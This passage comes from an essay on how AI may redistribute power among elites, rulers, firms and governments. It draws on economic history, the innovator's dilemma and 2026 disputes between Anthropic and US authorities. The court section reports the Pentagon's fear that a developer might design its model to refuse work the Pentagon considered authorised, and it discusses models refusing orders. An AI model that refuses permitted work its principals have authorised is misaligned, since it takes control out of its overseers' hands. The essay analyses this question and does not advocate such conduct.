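Both groups recovered in economies where people could still earn a good living by working, so their recovery does not show that elites always survive. The Southern families' connections were useful partly because they led to jobs and new businesses, and the Chinese grandchildren did well by earning more than other people. Labour-replacing AI would take away most of those opportunities. A family that lost its capital after that point might still have friends who could give it a contract or a board seat, but education and hard work would earn it little. Losing one's wealth during the change could therefore be harder to reverse than losing it in 1865 or 1949. This supports L Rudolf L's view that it will matter a great deal who owns capital when labour loses its value.

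Families can also keep an advantage without staying at the very top. Kalsi and Ward (2025), in *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, followed tens of millions of Americans and found that most of the extremely rich dropped out of the top group within their own lifetimes. More than 90% of the grandchildren of men in the richest 1% did not reach the richest 1%. Even so, a grandfather's wealth made reaching it much more likely. If 8% of the grandchildren did, for example, their chance would be eight times the average.

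### What has reduced inequality

New owners can replace old ones without making a country more equal. In Britain, for example, manufacturers and financiers took the landowners' place among the millionaires. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large reductions in the gap between rich and poor have nearly always followed one of four kinds of violent shock: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues.

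The Southern figures fit this in the short run. A white household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as the median white household before the Civil War, and 10 times as much in 1870. Ager and colleagues accept that war can level wealth quickly, but think established families regain prominence soon after it ends. That only partly contradicts Scheidel, since slaveholding families could regain their place relative to equally rich neighbours while the gap between rich and poor stayed smaller than before.

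Two of the four shocks reduced inequality because rulers and landlords needed people. If a plague kills 30% of a country's farm workers and leaves the fields intact, each survivor has 43% more land, and landlords have to compete for workers by paying more. If machines can farm the land, landlords buy more machines instead of raising wages. In mass wars, governments needed millions of soldiers to keep fighting, which made very high taxes on the rich easier to justify. A government with an army of drones would not need those soldiers.

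Revolution and state collapse don't depend on the value of labour, but AI police could make revolution much harder. So if Scheidel is right about the past, AI would weaken most of the forces that have reduced inequality. Reducing it would then depend more on governments choosing to tax or share capital in peacetime, which Scheidel's evidence suggests they have rarely done on a large scale. That evidence is less relevant to a world in which output doubles every few years, where a government could give a great deal to the poor without making the rich worse off than before.

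### Why some rulers block new technology

Ruling groups can also try to prevent technological change, even though a richer country yields more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) attribute this to the political replacement effect. A new technology raises output, but it also disrupts the arrangements that keep the ruler in power, for instance by enriching rivals or bringing angry workers together in cities. A ruler who expects to lose office does not expect to benefit from the later tax revenue.

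In their model, adopting the technology multiplies output by α. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ, and γ measures how much larger that advantage is if the ruler keeps the technology out. The ruler adopts it if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1),

where ½ + μ on the left and the whole expression on the right are the chances of staying in power with and without the technology. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. The last term on the right is there because citizens are readier to throw out a ruler who has kept them poorer. Suppose the technology raises output by 10%, so α = 1.1, and γ = 3.

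| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of staying if the ruler adopts | Chance of staying if the ruler blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiercely contested | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| Somewhat secure | 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| Completely secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with strong challengers has little advantage to protect and will probably fall if the economy stagnates. A completely secure ruler will survive either way and might as well collect the extra tax. Rulers in between have an advantage worth protecting that the technology could take away. With these numbers, they block the technology when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

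A foreign threat can lead a ruler to adopt a technology they would otherwise block, because a backward country is easier to invade. Without a threat, adopting is worth 0.66 to the somewhat secure ruler and blocking is worth 0.70, so the ruler blocks. Now suppose there is a threat, and the ruler has an 88% chance of avoiding invasion with the technology and an 80% chance without it. Adopting is then worth 0.66 × 0.88 = 0.58 and blocking 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so the ruler adopts.

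Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some European countries industrialised late. In 1860, industrial output per person was 64 in Britain, 11 in Austria-Hungary and 8 in Russia, on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. The rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia distrusted railways and factories. Russia's rulers changed their minds after losing the Crimean War, but the revolution of 1905 showed that their fears had been justified. Britain's landowners contributed little to industry but did not resist it, because the House of Lords made them feel secure. Prussia's landowners became more open to industry after they allied with industrialists.

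Nobody can observe μ directly, which weakens this account. It is easy to say afterwards that British landowners must have felt secure and Russian ones insecure. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative and say it needs proper statistical tests. The better evidence is that officials in Austria-Hungary and Prussia openly cited fear of revolution or socialism as a reason to oppose railways and factories.

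The effect of foreign threats probably applies to AI, because a government that would like to hold AI back for domestic reasons has to consider what its rivals will do. But the model assumes that new technology makes rulers less secure, which may not be true of AI. After Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, the same grievances led to less unrest. If AI makes a ruler more secure, the ruler has no reason to block it and good reason to stop others from getting it.

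### Guns and books in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman sultans, for example, quickly adopted gunpowder weapons but did not officially allow anyone to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters, until 1729, almost three centuries after the printing press was invented in Europe.

Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians did so in the 1560s, with permission to print in their own alphabets, so neither ignorance of printing nor general hostility to new things can explain the difference. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans restricted printing in Arabic characters because they relied on Muslim religious authorities to persuade people to obey and pay taxes. Those authorities preached in the sultan's name and controlled most teaching, which took place face to face, and cheap books would have let people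 learn without them.

In Cosgel, Miceli and Rubin's model, the ruler cares about revenue, which is the country's output multiplied by the share the ruler can collect. Suppose output is 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it. If free printing would raise output to 110 but cut the sultan's share to 17% because fewer people listened to the preachers, revenue would fall from 20 to 18.7. If the sultan let only minorities print, output might rise to 102 with no loss of authority, and revenue would rise to 20.4. Guns, by contrast, strengthened the sultan's hold on the population. *Guns and Books* (Cosgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009), an earlier version of the argument, says that firearms made revolt less attractive, while printing would have made it more likely to happen and to succeed.

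The model can also explain why the policy ended. By the eighteenth century, local notables had become more important in collecting taxes and keeping order, so the sultan relied less on the religious authorities. European rulers already depended less on the Church when the press arrived, and opponents of printing there had less success. The scribes of Paris delayed it by only 20 years.

Nobody has found the Ottoman edict of 1485 that many books say banned printing. Coşgel and colleagues still think printing was severely restricted, partly because the permission granted in the 1720s describes the technology as something that had been hidden. Low demand for books may also have contributed to the delay. Historians put literacy in the empire at around 2–3% even in the early nineteenth century, though this may be partly because there was so little to read. *Ottoman Governance and Development*,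 published in Broadstreet, argues that the delay held back education in the lands the Ottomans ruled, which had far fewer presses than the rest of Europe in 1700.

A government today could follow the sultans' example by using AI in its army and police while limiting what the public can do with it. DeepSeek's models already come close to this, since China's security services use them but the public can't get answers from them on some political subjects. Separating state and public use is harder with AI than it was with guns and books, because the same general model can help an officer plan a raid and a student write a pamphlet. Restricting access can partly keep the two apart, since a developer can give a ministry functions that it withholds from the public. But restrictions do little once people have downloaded an open-weight model, which is easier to hide than a printing press.

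### Which states gain from military change

When a new weapon appears, the strongest states usually have the most money to spend on it but also the most to unlearn. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it well. Expensive innovations that fit the way existing forces work favour states that are already rich and strong. Cheap innovations that require new kinds of units, training and careers favour newcomers, who have fewer senior officers with a stake in the old methods.

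Nuclear weapons cost a great deal to develop, but an air force that already had bombers could deliver them without changing much else. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires an armed group to reorganise. Some long-established groups never took it up, while newer ones built themselves around it. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, which helps explain why so few navies used them well.

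AI requires both money and reorganisation. Training a frontier model takes chips and power stations that only a few states and companies can afford, so it favours the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Using AI agents throughout an army mostly requires reorganising it. When Project Maven shrank the US military's missile-targeting teams, the military had to decide what to do with the people it no longer needed and who would answer for the results. A small country with a new drone force might make such changes faster than a large one with 200 generals. The advantage of money also fades as older capabilities get cheaper, but an army can stay badly organised for decades.

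This gives middle powers some reason for hope, but only if the best AI isn't so much better that organisation stops mattering. A well-run force with last year's models can beat a badly run one with slightly better models, but it probably can't beat an opponent whose AI can break into all its computers in an afternoon. AI could also make reorganisation easier. Horowitz's theory is about institutions made of people, who need retraining and resent losing their posts. A government that trusted AI enough could replace an entire headquarters with it at once, though the officers advising it on whether to do so would lose their jobs.

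### A company that governed

The East India Company is the usual precedent for a firm that acquires the powers of a state. It began as a trading company in 1600 and gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. As Mukunda describes, it also minted coins and ran courts, and its soldiers swore loyalty to the company rather than the Crown.

Britain nationalised the East India Company after the Indian revolt of 1857, but Parliament had been extending its control over the company since 1773. That year the company was short of money, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to regulate its government of Bengal. In 1784 Parliament put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers, and in 1813 it ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India. By 1857 the company was governing India largely on the state's behalf, which made the final takeover much easier.

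These steps also show how a firm can influence the state that is supposed to control it. Many members of Parliament owned the company's shares or took its money in the 1770s, so some of those deciding whether to regulate it stood to lose if they did. Few of its shareholders were great landowners. Between 1756 and 1791 most were people such as merchants, bankers, clergymen, officers and shopkeepers, according to research that Doepke and Zilibotti cite. The company's profits thus helped enrich the classes that would later overtake the aristocracy.

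When an AI company needs money or electricity, its government has the same kind of chance to restrain it that Parliament had with the East India Company in 1773. That chance ends when the company can support itself. In most other respects, governments are in a stronger position now. The East India Company's territory was months away by ship, so its officials could act long before London heard about it, whereas the people who run AI companies live under the jurisdiction of the state that might want to restrain them.

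A government that waits could find it harder to take control of an AI company than Britain did with the East India Company. Britain always had its own army and navy, which could function without the company, so it was able to send troops to India in 1857 and take the company's army under the Crown the following year. A state whose own forces ran on a company's AI would need that company's cooperation to take it over, unless the state had kept a working copy of the models and people who knew how to run them.

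## Whether established firms survive a change of technology

The East India Company lost its power to a government, but companies more often lose theirs to a competitor that takes their customers by offering something better. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this "creative destruction" and thought it made monopolies temporary. But a dominant company usually has more money, customers and engineers than any newcomer, so it could introduce the better product itself. Whether it does depends partly on how much it would gain.

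### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Suppose one company sells all of a country's accounting software and makes a profit of $60 million a year. An AI accountant would make a profit of $100 million a year for a company that had the market to itself. The existing monopolist would gain only $40 million a year from it, because the new product would displace the profit on the old one. A newcomer has no old profit to lose, so it would gain the full $100 million if the AI accountant made the old software worthless. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect.

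Arrow assumed that nobody could take the monopolist's market while it did nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982 and got the opposite result. Suppose some customers would keep the old software, so that a newcomer selling the AI accountant would make $45 million a year and the old company $25 million. Together they would make less than the $100 million a monopolist would make, because they would compete on price. If someone auctioned the only patent on the AI accountant, the newcomer would bid at most the equivalent of $45 million a year. The monopolist would bid up to $75 million a year, the difference between its profits with and without the patent, so it would win and remain a monopolist.

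One formula covers both results. Let q be the chance that a newcomer introduces the product if the old company doesn't, and let r be the profit, in millions of dollars, that the old company would then have left. By introducing the product first, the old company gains

100 − [(1 − q) × 60 + q × r].

| Chance that a newcomer does it otherwise (q) | Old company's gain if its software becomes worthless (r = 0) | Old company's gain if some customers keep it (r = 25) |
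| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 52 | 47 |
| 80% | 88 | 68 |
| 100% | 100 | 75 |
| For comparison, a newcomer's gain | 100 | 45 |

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat, so q, the chance that a newcomer gets the new product if the monopolist doesn't, is 0%. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the newcomer is sure to get the patent if the monopolist doesn't, so q is 100%. Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that research never guarantees success, which puts real companies somewhere in between. If the new product will make the old one worthless, the established company gains less than a newcomer unless q is 100%, so it invests less. If the old product will keep some of its customers, the established company gains more than a newcomer once q exceeds about 14%.

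Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, notes that it is easy to construct examples in which a monopolist whose old product still sells invests more than twice as much as a newcomer. He also lists the conditions under which a monopolist can keep newcomers out by outbidding them, including that the patent gives complete protection and that there is no other way into the market. Neither condition describes AI well, since several labs could build an AI accountant by different methods. If the monopolist pays one lab $46 million a year to stay out and a second lab appears, it will have to pay $92 million a year, which is more than the $75 million it is protecting.

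### Skills, habits and distribution

A company may also want to change but be unable to. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Tushman and Anderson studied cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers. Existing firms introduced most of the changes that built on their skills, while newcomers introduced most of those that made these skills useless.

Henderson and Clark showed in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) that firms can fail even when they understand every part of a new product. They studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, forerunners of the machines that ASML sells today. Successive generations used similar parts but changed how the parts worked together, and the leading firms repeatedly lost their position. They had organised their engineers around the parts of the old machine, so nobody was responsible for noticing how the connections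 between parts had changed. A law firm could make the same mistake if it bought excellent AI for research, drafting and billing but kept separate departments that pass documents to one another. It might then lose to a newcomer whose AI handles a case from start to finish.

Old firms sometimes survive with a worse product because they own something else that customers need. In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997), Tripsas found that established makers of typesetting machines could keep their customers even when newcomers had better machines, partly because printers wanted typefaces that the old firms owned. *Knowledge, firm boundaries, and innovation* examines makers of industrial robots when accurate, electrically controlled robots were challenging mechanical ones that customers valued for their strength. It argues that firms with both the technical knowledge and the links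 to customers in-house have an advantage during such a change.

AI could make an accounting software company's code worthless while its customer records, sales staff and reputation with the tax authority remain as valuable as before. These assets would protect the company for a while. But if customers stay mainly because moving ten years of records is tedious, AI that can move them in an afternoon would remove much of that protection.

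### How often newcomers have won

Most of the evidence that old firms fail to innovate comes from studies of single industries, which researchers may have picked because the old firms failed. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tried to avoid this problem by starting from a list of household durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. They identified 93 significant innovations since 1850 and found reliable information on 64. Three experts rated how much each innovation's technology differed from what came before and how much more it offered customers, and their ratings classed 53 as radical.

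Firms that already sold the previous kind of product introduced 47% of the radical innovations. Their share was 27% before the Second World War and 74% after it. Firms with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42%, although they never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers. Chandy and Tellis suggest that large firms improved after the war by dividing into competing units. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko sold the first quartz watch in 1969 after a contest between two of its divisions. A leading Swiss maker of mechanical watches waited until its position was much weaker.

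The post-war percentage represents only about 17 of 23 innovations. It also measures who sold a product first, not who survived. Hattori-Seiko counts as an established firm in these figures, and so would the Swiss company if it had been first, so an innovation by one established firm can still ruin most of the others. The figures therefore suggest that large firms as a group can cope with new technology, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular firm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* describes a working paper in which J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul similarly found that established firms were more likely than smaller ones to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

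Hard disk drives are the best-known case of newcomers beating established firms. The disks shrank in steps from 14 inches to 2.5 inches, and each step brought in new manufacturers. Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* reports that only about half of the existing manufacturers moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years later than the newcomers on average. To find out why, Igami modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998, using 259 yearly observations of firms. He then ran the model again, assuming that existing firms ignored the sales a new drive would take from their old one.

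The published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) concludes that this fear of losing their own sales explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between old firms and newcomers. The old firms hesitated even though they could develop the new drives much more cheaply and had strong reasons to keep rivals out. Arrow's effect was therefore stronger than Gilbert and Newbery's in this industry.

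AI could make companies easier to reorganise, as it could armies, and so remove some of the weaknesses that Henderson and Clark described. But if disk drives are typical, a bigger problem is companies' reluctance to destroy a profitable product, and a company run entirely by AI and told to maximise its own profit would still be reluctant. Its shareholders could protect themselves better than the company could, by buying shares in the newcomer too.

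A victory for newcomers doesn't guarantee lasting competition. In the disk drive industry, about a dozen global manufacturers merged into three between 1996 and 2015 (Igami and Uetake, 2016).

### Companies that build AI

The older technology companies still own most of the world's AI compute and rent much of it to newer labs. They have been less successful at keeping newcomers out of model building.

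Google's delay with chatbots resembles the disk drive makers' hesitation. Google had already built a conversational model, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it did not open a rival chatbot to the public until March 2023. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on search advertisements, which brought in most of Google's revenue. Google also worried about publishing false answers, so the threat to advertising revenue may not have been the main reason for the delay.

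The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI was strengthening established firms. Two years earlier, the market had looked open to challengers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI. By 2025 the important companies were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

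That list shows that few companies can build frontier models, but it is weak evidence that established companies always win. Three of the six companies did not exist before 2015. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was preparing to list its shares at more than sixteen times that valuation. A valuation is only a forecast of profit, but this one implies that investors expect much of the profit from AI to go to a company founded in 2021. But two of the four challengers from 2023 had dropped off the list by 2025, so an individual newcomer's chances were poor.

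Owning part of a newcomer protects an old firm's shareholders but weakens the firm's reason to compete with it. Suppose the accounting company owns 30% of the lab that builds the AI accountant and earns another $15 million a year renting computers to it. If the lab makes $100 million a year and the old software becomes worthless, the company still receives $45 million a year, so it loses a quarter of its former profit instead of all of it. But it would gain only $55 million a year by building the product first, compared with $100 million without the stake and the rental income.

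This protection lasts only while the old firm keeps its stake and the lab needs the firm's computers. The stake shrinks whenever the lab issues new shares to other investors. Computing power is easier to sell to several labs at once, so its owner depends less on picking the winner. The Hindustan Times opinion column *AI wars* observes that Musk has moved from attacking the leading labs to selling them computing power at a steep markup.

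The costs of AI also favour a small number of developers, whether old or new. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that developers can improve a model using what they learn from customers, which helps those that already have many customers. These developers can also spread the development cost over more people. If a model costs $10 billion to develop, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with a billion has to recover only $10. An old firm with a billion email or phone users therefore starts with an advantage, provided those users accept its model. Open-weight models limit this advantage, because a company that downloads one can avoid most of the development cost.

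### Companies that use AI

Most established companies will buy AI to help them make or sell something else, and for them it is often a cheaper way to do existing work. Gilbert finds modest support for the idea that such improvements are worth more to large companies, because the savings grow with the amount they produce. If AI saves $2 on every insurance claim and costs $1 million to adapt to an insurer's systems, an insurer that handles 10 million claims a year saves $20 million a year. One that handles 100,000 saves $200,000 a year and may decide not to adopt it.

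*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job advertisements and employees' CVs to measure how much American companies invested in AI in the 2010s. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products. This growth was mostly in companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

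That evidence comes from a time when companies had to hire scarce specialists and collect their own data to make much use of AI. They can now rent a general model by the month. If adapting it costs the small insurer $50,000 instead of $1 million, the investment pays for itself in three months. The advantage of size then depends on what the AI cannot supply, such as a licence, a large reserve of capital or customers' trust. The *AI wars* column suggests that somebody may soon build one of the 500 largest American companies from a bedroom. This is a guess, but it would reverse the pattern of the 2010s, when AI mostly helped companies that could afford a department for it.

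Being late may also matter less for a company that uses AI than for one that builds it. A disk drive maker that decided to move to a new drive size still had to redesign its product and set up new assembly lines, whereas an insurer can rent the newest AI model on the day its developer releases it. But reorganising the company around the model will take time, so a newcomer with no old departments could keep an advantage for several years even if both rent the same AI.

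Firms that build AI and firms that use it can fare differently. A few labs could dominate model building but compete hard enough to keep AI cheap, in which case established insurers, banks and manufacturers would keep much of the gain from using it. If one lab had no serious rival, it could raise its price until it captured most of the savings. An established insurer might then survive with its customers and brand intact but earn no more than before.

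### What the heads of older firms complained about in 2026

A lab could also learn its customers' business and then compete with them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has made this argument most fully. In June 2026 he compared the spread of AI to the early years of globalisation and warned that it could hollow out whole industries (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*).

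The following month Nadella published an essay called "The Reverse Information Paradox". According to PPC Land, it starts from Arrow's 1962 paper, which also contains the argument about monopolists. Arrow observed that information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Nadella thinks AI creates a similar problem for the buyer, because a company has to share what it knows with a model to get good work from it, and so gives up knowledge as well as money. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella*, he contrasts this with older software such as Word, whose seller learned nothing about the contracts customers wrote with it.

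The risk a firm takes by sharing its knowledge with an AI lab depends on how likely that knowledge is to reach competitors. Suppose an insurer has a method of pricing risks that earns it $30 million a year more than its rivals, and AI would save it $10 million a year. If using the AI would expose the method with probability p, the expected loss is $30p million a year, so the insurer should use it if p is below one third. It might accept a higher risk if its rivals were already using AI to cut their prices. A contract can forbid the lab to train on the insurer's data, but the insurer may struggle to check that the lab complies.

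Nadella went further in a television interview in late July, saying that a firm without control over its AI "will not remain a firm because you've essentially outsourced your thinking". He advised companies to keep records of how their employees use AI, so that they can later train their own open-weight models, and to build systems that let them replace any one model. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, notes that Microsoft would profit from this advice because it rents out computers on which companies can run open-weight models. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* adds that Microsoft helped create the problem.

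Microsoft itself also depends on a lab. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, the interviewer reports finding no documentation for using Microsoft's Copilot Cowork with any models except Anthropic's. So even if Nadella's advice is self-interested, it may describe a danger that Microsoft knows from experience.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI is about devices. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in a federal court in California. According to MacRumors' *Apple Sues OpenAI for Stealing Trade Secrets to Build AI Hardware* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI asked job candidates from Apple to bring unreleased components to interviews, and that it persuaded a supplier to use a secret Apple metal-finishing technique by falsely claiming to have Apple's permission. OpenAI replied that it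 has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Sues OpenAI, Alleging Former Employees Stole Confidential Hardware Trade Secrets* (2026).

The *AI wars* column presents the lawsuit as an excuse for Apple's slow progress in AI. It also mocks Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, by comparing him to diners who complain that the food is bad and the portions are too small. Its general point is fair, since shareholders expect the heads of established companies to protect their business by every available means. These executives' complaints are good evidence that they feel threatened, but not of how much damage the labs have done. Some customers evidently share Nadella's concern, however, as the column also mentions large companies turning to Chinese open-weight models, partly to keep their data away from the American labs.

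The lawsuit is better evidence of how a newcomer acquires what it lacks. OpenAI had capable models but little experience of making devices. In 2025 it paid a reported $6.5 billion for io Products, a hardware company started by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and gained more than 50 engineers. According to the complaint, more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple's knowledge of materials, suppliers and manufacturing is the kind of asset that protected the makers of typesetting machines, but much of it is held by employees who can resign. If AI did their work, Apple could keep its knowledge when they left, but it would have to trust the AI's supplier.

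## Whether governments can still command AI companies

A government that distrusts its AI supplier can sue it or find another, as a company can, but it can also give the supplier orders. In 2026 the US government twice tried to make Anthropic act against its wishes. It failed to make the company drop two limits on military use of its models, but it got the company to withdraw its two newest models within hours.

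### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

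On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to comply. It is hard to reconcile treating the company as too dangerous to use with treating it as essential.

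Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This was a much bigger threat than losing the $200 million contract, because Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, also works for the military. The contract was worth about 0.2% of what Anthropic raised from investors in the first nine months of 2026.

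The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might use that supplier to sabotage them. The secretary must first find in writing that no milder measure would work. The law gives the secretary no power over what military contractors do in the rest of their business.

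Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo's main claim was that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it, a claim the government had since backed away from. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She made her earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused to suspend it even briefly, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

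A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought Anthropic's motives irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions isn't the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

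The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It can't stop them from doing other business with Anthropic, and other federal agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

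The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were considering different risks. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't change or shut down a copy that the military has installed. It therefore can't switch off an army's AI in the middle of a war, which is one of the main fears about private AI suppliers. But Anthropic decides how to train the next version, which a military will need if it wants to keep up.

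The appeals court's ruling also bears on whether AI will refuse illegitimate orders. If it stands, the Pentagon can blacklist a company over what its models refuse to do. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no developer can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that wants military contracts now has a financial reason not to build models that refuse illegitimate orders.

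Competition among AI companies helped the Pentagon more than either law did. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Transformer reported that by mid-June, 16 weeks later, more than two-thirds of the department had moved to other suppliers. At that pace, the full move would take about 24 weeks, within the six months allowed, although the most difficult systems probably come last. But the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the new Mythos model.

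### How the June order worked

The second confrontation was much shorter. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before releasing it. According to Transformer, the testers included the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI for the Commerce Department, and nobody told Anthropic to hold the model back. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify flaws in some software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly mentioned this to officials on a call scheduled for other reasons. The government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor.

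On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. When Amodei protested that the order meant taking the models off the market, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the point.

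Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to have a licence for something other companies can still do without one. These letters are private and take effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick's letter relied on a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence.

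Lawyers doubted that the power stretched this far. Earlier letters named particular buyers, while this one covered every foreigner, and it restricted the use of a model as well as its transfer. Export law mostly deals with goods, software and know-how that leave the country, but someone in Paris who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's parameters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports questions about whether the government can decide who may use an AI system. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Congress to Lutnick, raised similar concerns on 18 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court had to rule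 on these questions.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. They included large American firms and government agencies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The last promise is vague, but it also covers future models and gives officials a say in releases, a power Congress never voted to give them.

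OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

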